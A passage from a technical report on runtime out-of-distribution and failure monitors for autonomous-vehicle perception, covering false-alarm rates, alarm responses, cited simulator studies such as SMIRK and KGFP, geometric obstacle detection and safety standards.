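In reality, whatever caused a false alarm, such as a shadow or a patch of tar, is usually still in view in the next frame, a tenth of a second later. If a false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into each next frame, it lasts 10 frames on average, so 36 false frames an hour form 3.6 runs. Of these runs, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% last at least three frames, which leaves 2.9 false alarms an hour.

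*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) shows how strongly errors can cluster. In simulated tests of SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system, the camera network missed the pedestrian in 0.14% of images with a pedestrian within 80 metres. If the misses had been independent, about 0.002% of five-frame sequences would have contained two or more. The actual share was 0.13%, about 70 times as high.

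Waiting for three flagged frames in a row also delays the alarm and misses more real obstacles. The third frame comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and at 50 km/h the vehicle travels 2.8 metres in that time. If the detector flags a real obstacle in 80% of frames, each independently of the others, it flags three in a row only 51% of the time. Requiring two frames out of three raises the chance of an alarm to 90%.

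The team can make the rule more selective by checking the alarm's location. Dirt on the lens stays in one place in the image, whereas a real obstacle keeps its position on the road as the vehicle approaches. This check would not remove the alarm for the tar patch, which is also fixed to the road.

### What the vehicle does after an alarm

Hodge and colleagues recommend deciding before deployment how to respond to alerts, including what to do immediately, how to assess the impact and how to correct the cause. The acceptable false alarm rate depends on that response.

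| Response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| Save a recording | Storage and a reviewer's time. With 10-second clips, 36 false alarms produce six minutes of recordings per hour |
| Slow from 50 to 30 km/h for 100 m | About five seconds of delay, and some risk from following traffic |
| Hand over to a driver | An unnecessary interruption, after which the driver may take the next alarm less seriously |
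| Stop | A possible collision from behind, and a blocked lane |

Handing control to the driver is a poor response to an object 40 metres ahead. If the driver needs three seconds to take over, the vehicle travels 42 metres first, which is more than its stopping distance. A handover suits the condition warning better, because there is usually more time to respond to fog and darkness.

A driver's presence also changes how serious each error is. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard in SMIRK, but judged that the driver could still control it by braking. Needless emergency braking can also be fatal, and they judged that the driver could not counteract it. In a vehicle without a driver, nobody can correct either error.

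*Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Yuhas and Easwaran, 2023) gives a missed hazard a severity of 3, because it can lead to a head-on collision, and needless braking a severity of 1, because another vehicle may hit the car from behind. If P is the probability of an obstacle, braking has the lower expected severity when 3P > 1 − P, which means when P is above 25%.

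Even this modest requirement is hard to meet because obstacles are rare. Suppose one frame in a million shows an unknown object in the path. For P to reach 25%, the observed score must be about 333,000 times as common in frames with an obstacle as in frames without one. The lowest FPR95 on the obstacle track, 0.08%, corresponds to a ratio of about 1,200 (0.95 / 0.0008). The two ratios are not directly comparable, because FPR95 is measured over pixels rather than whole frames, but the gap is large enough to justify using several thresholds. A low threshold could save a recording, a higher one could slow the vehicle while more frames arrive, and only strong and lasting evidence would trigger hard braking.

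### Running time and emergency braking

On a vehicle, the OOD detector often shares a processor with the network it monitors, so a more accurate detector can delay the main network. Yuhas and Easwaran designed the detector and main network together for a Jetson Nano, a small embedded computer with 2 GB of memory. The main network was a small version of YOLO that detected vehicles and pedestrians. The best OOD detector was an autoencoder that compressed each image into 50 numbers and checked the one that responded most to rain.

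The vehicle brakes if either network raises an alarm. A missed hazard therefore requires both to fail, while a false alarm from either is enough to brake for nothing. Larger images make both networks more accurate but also slower, and the system discards any result that arrives after the deadline. The researchers searched for the image sizes and thresholds with the lowest risk:

R = 3 · P(no braking for a hazard) + 1 · P(braking without a hazard)

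| System | Frames per second | YOLO image | OOD image | Processor time used | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO only | 4 | 192 × 192 | – | 92.5% | 0.63 |
| YOLO and OOD detector | 4 | 160 × 160 | 64 × 64 | 92.3% | 0.21 |
| YOLO and OOD detector | 3 | 384 × 384 | 16 × 16 | 66.5% | 0.27 |
| YOLO and OOD detector | 5 | No workable design | – | – | – |

At four frames a second, adding the OOD detector cut the risk by two thirds without using more processor time. Yuhas and Easwaran report this as a 42.3% reduction, which is the absolute difference in risk (0.423). The best design used a smaller input image for YOLO than before, so they would not have found it by choosing each network separately.

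The size of the benefit depends on the test data. The images came from a driving simulator with artificial rain, and eight of the ten equally common rain levels counted as OOD, so an OOD detector had far more chances to help than it would on ordinary roads. Most of the remaining risk came from needless braking, which would probably matter even more where hazards are rare.

Newer hardware is much faster. De Martino and colleagues, for example, ran PixOOD at 75 frames a second on an embedded computer. Developers still need to time both networks while they run together, and to check the slowest frames as well as the average. Shoeb and colleagues suggest speeding up a large detector by storing its numbers with lower precision or by training a smaller network to imitate it.

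### SMIRK and an alarm that cancels braking

An OOD alarm has the opposite effect in SMIRK, where it prevents braking. SMIRK runs in a simulator and brakes only for pedestrians, on the assumption that other systems in the car deal with other obstacles. It works in four steps:

1. A radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds.
2. A YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian.
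3. An autoencoder reconstructs the part of the image inside the pedestrian's box. If the error is too large, SMIRK treats the object as OOD and does not brake.
4. A set of simple rules checks whether the detection is physically plausible.

The autoencoder is meant to stop the car from braking for something that only resembles a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues first gave it the whole image, but the background hid the differences between objects. The autoencoder was also unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects within 10 metres.

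The developers trained the system on three adult figures and tested it on three other figures: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. The OOD objects in this test were cubes and pyramids.

| Result on the verification images | Requirement | Without autoencoder | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% (330) | 0.015% (23) |
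| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% (165) | 3.2% (2,927) |

The autoencoder brought false detections below the limit, so SMIRK now met both requirements. But it removed 307 false detections while adding 2,762 misses, or nine misses for each false detection removed. Of those misses, 2,546 involved the construction worker. The monitor most likely rejected him because he looked unlike the training figures, so an alarm over a harmless difference created a hazard by discarding a real pedestrian whom YOLO had correctly detected.

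In complete driving scenarios, SMIRK braked for the pedestrian in all 25 cases and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 and 20 metres away. In 13 further scenarios with basic shapes, such as cubes and pyramids, it never braked. These results support the safety case for SMIRK's narrow conditions, which are a rural road in clear daylight with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. They offer little evidence about real roads, where objects are more varied than the shapes tested.

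In the example vehicle, an OOD alarm can add a warning when the network detects a person, but it should not cancel braking for that person.

### Accidents avoided and journeys interrupted

To measure a monitor's benefit, developers can run the same scenarios with and without it. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes this approach, which simulators make practical because they can repeat a scene exactly. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures for the comparison:

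- Safety gain = average of (safety with the monitor − safety without it)
- Residual hazard = average of (safety with perfect perception − safety with the monitor)
- Availability cost = average of (progress without the monitor − progress with it)

Safety gain plus residual hazard equals the hazard before the monitor was added. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same three measures for another driving monitor.

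Guerin and colleagues tested a simulated car in a scene where a pedestrian stepped out from between parked vehicles. They ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and noise. Their monitor, which was simpler than an OOD network, stopped the car when image contrast fell too low or when a detected box appeared suddenly.

| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
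|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Judged by detection errors, the monitor caught about three quarters of the hazard with little downside. When accidents and driving time were measured instead, it prevented about four of eight accidents but cut driving time by 80%, partly because a single alarm ended the run. A monitor that slowed the car and then let it continue would have lost less time.

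Safety gain can also be negative. In a drone-landing test by the same team, the monitor sometimes rejected a good landing site when no better one was available. Needless braking can likewise make a road vehicle less safe.

Suppose that, in 10,000 hours of driving, the example vehicle would hit six unknown objects without a monitor and two with one. If the monitor also causes one needless stop an hour, and one in 5,000 of those stops leads to a rear-end collision, it prevents four collisions and causes two. With 36 needless stops an hour, it would cause 72. These numbers are invented, but they show why the team needs to estimate how dangerous a false alarm is before it can say a detector makes the vehicle safer.

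### Predicting missed people instead of novelty

A network can still be right about an unfamiliar image, which is the basis of the out-of-model-scope argument. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, March 2026) applies this idea to object detection with KGFP, a monitor that predicts whether YOLOv8 has missed any people in an image.

The researchers ran YOLOv8 on photographs from COCO and labelled an image "unsafe" if the detector had missed at least one person. KGFP then learned from these labels in three steps:

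1. Combine YOLOv8's internal features with features from the pretrained model DINO.
2. Turn the combined features into one vector of 64 numbers and the DINO features into another.
3. Train the two vectors to point in similar directions for safe images and in different directions for unsafe ones.

KGFP raises an alarm when the cosine similarity between the vectors falls below a threshold. The researchers set this threshold to reject 5% of the safe validation images and kept it fixed for all tests. The table shows how many people YOLOv8 found in the images that each monitor accepted. COCO-O contains six kinds of unfamiliar image, including sketches, tattoos and scenes in bad weather.

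| Monitor | Learns from missed people | COCO | COCO-O, weather | COCO-O, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.3% | 66.1% | 29.1% |
| GRAM | No | 65.4% | 67.8% | 29.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | No | 65.1% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| ViM | No | 65.5% | 67.3% | 32.4% |
| DINO features with a simple classifier | Yes | 69.1% | 65.2% | 30.0% |
| KGFP | Yes | 84.5% | 71.4% | 34.2% |

The three novelty scores barely distinguish safe images from unsafe ones among ordinary COCO photographs. The best has an AUROC of 54.3%, compared with 92.9% for KGFP. This is strong evidence that novelty is a poor predictor of whether a detector will miss people in familiar scenes.

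The angle comparison probably contributes little to this success. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary classifier that used both sets of features, the result on COCO was still 83.7%. Most of the gain seems to come from combining the two sets of features and training on actual misses.

KGFP is much less convincing on unfamiliar images. On COCO-O, it averages only 1.4 points more than nearest neighbours, which beats it on handmade objects, while ViM beats it on sketches. KGFP reaches 34.2% on unfamiliar images in Zimmermann and colleagues' results, although they conclude that it reaches 85% there too.

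The rise from 64.3% to 84.5% also does not mean YOLOv8 finds more people. The vehicle still has to handle the rejected images, as in the filtering test on Indian roads. Crowded scenes offer more chances to miss someone, so KGFP may partly be rejecting crowds. Comparing it with a monitor that only counts detected people would test this. A 5% false alarm rate would also mean up to 1,800 false alarms an hour at 10 frames a second.

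KGFP could complement an OOD detector in the example vehicle but not replace it. KGFP needs labelled examples of the objects that the detector misses, so it cannot learn about a fallen ladder in advance. The team would have to train it on driving scenes. They would also have to measure its speed, because it runs a second large network and Zimmermann and colleagues did not report its processing time.

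### Obstacle detection from geometry alone

A vehicle can avoid hitting an object without knowing whether the object is unfamiliar. It can measure the road surface and treat anything that rises above it as an obstacle, as the original Lost and Found detector did. This approach needs no class list or proxy outliers, and its threshold is a height in centimetres, which is easier to relate to damage than an OOD score.

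A related open question for camera networks, according to Shoeb and colleagues, is whether to use a segmentation network with built-in OOD detection or to find the road first and then separate it from anything lying on it.

Low objects are the main difficulty for geometric methods. A stereo camera estimates distance from disparity, the shift of a point between the left and right images. The top of an obstacle differs in disparity from the road visible behind it by

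Δd = f · B · h / (Z · H)

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the two lenses, h the obstacle's height, Z its distance and H the height of the camera. With f = 2,300 pixels, B = 0.2 metres and H = 1.2 metres, an obstacle 15 cm high at 40 metres produces a difference of 1.4 pixels. For a plank 5 cm high, the difference is less than half a pixel, which noise or a slight bump in the road could hide.

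Lidar beams can miss such low objects too. Flattened cardboard has almost no height, but a camera may still capture its colour and edges.

Geometric methods can also flag harmless things that rise above the road, such as a plastic bag, tall grass or a cloud of spray. An OOD score does not solve this, because a plastic bag is also outside the Cityscapes classes. To tell a bag from a rock, the system must recognize the object to some extent or use evidence such as the bag drifting in the wind.

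The two approaches miss different objects, so the example vehicle should use both. Geometry can reveal a pallet that the camera network confidently labels "road". The camera's OOD score can flag a low object before enough laser beams reach it. The team should count false alarms from the combined system, since either method can now trigger one on a bag or a shadow.

### Safety standards and the evidence they need

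ISO 26262, the established safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed, for example because a perception network cannot recognise an object. Borg and colleagues worked from a draft of ISO 21448 and summarise its process:

- Identify hazards and the conditions that trigger them.
- Change the system if the risk is too high.
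- Verify that it handles the known hazardous scenarios.
- Search for unknown hazardous scenarios and show that the remaining risk is small enough.

An OOD detector can help reduce a known risk, and its recordings can reveal scenarios that nobody had listed. Borg and colleagues note that the standard sets high-level requirements and leaves each developer to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. The team therefore has to justify its own values for X and Y.

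ISO/PAS 8800, which deals with AI in road vehicles, was still in preparation when Borg and colleagues wrote. They expected developers to need a solid safety argument to show they comply. For SMIRK, they followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that calls for 34 pieces of documentation, from system requirements to a log of erroneous behaviour.

A safety argument is clearer if each monitor has its own function. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitor in a study of aircraft landing. One checks that the aircraft is within its intended operating conditions, one looks for inputs unlike the training data, and one looks for signs that the network is failing. The example vehicle's condition warning, object alarm and a failure predictor such as KGFP would roughly fill these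 roles, respectively.

Test results can support a narrow claim, for example that a specific software version detected a certain share of staged objects up to 40 metres away on certain roads, with a measured number of false alarms per hour. To support a claim with 95% confidence that the detector finds at least 95% of such objects, it must find all 59 of 59 independent test objects, counting multiple frames of the same object as one, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%.

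Even a perfect result would apply only to objects like those in the sample. Nobody can list everything that might fall onto a road, so a test cannot establish that a detector finds "unknown objects" in general. Hodge and colleagues argue that the safety case must also cover the vehicle's whole working life, with monitoring that logs any violation of its assumptions.

Data from vehicles in service would fill part of this gap. SMIRK, the emergency-braking study and the pedestrian test by Guerin and colleagues all used simulators, and KGFP used general photographs, so none of them shows how often such alarms would be right in everyday traffic. Shoeb and colleagues also found little research on how OOD segmentation affects a vehicle's planning. A carmaker or robotaxi operator could usefully report hours driven, alarms per hour, the share of alarms that reviewers confirmed, and obstacles that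 the detector missed but another sensor or a person detected.
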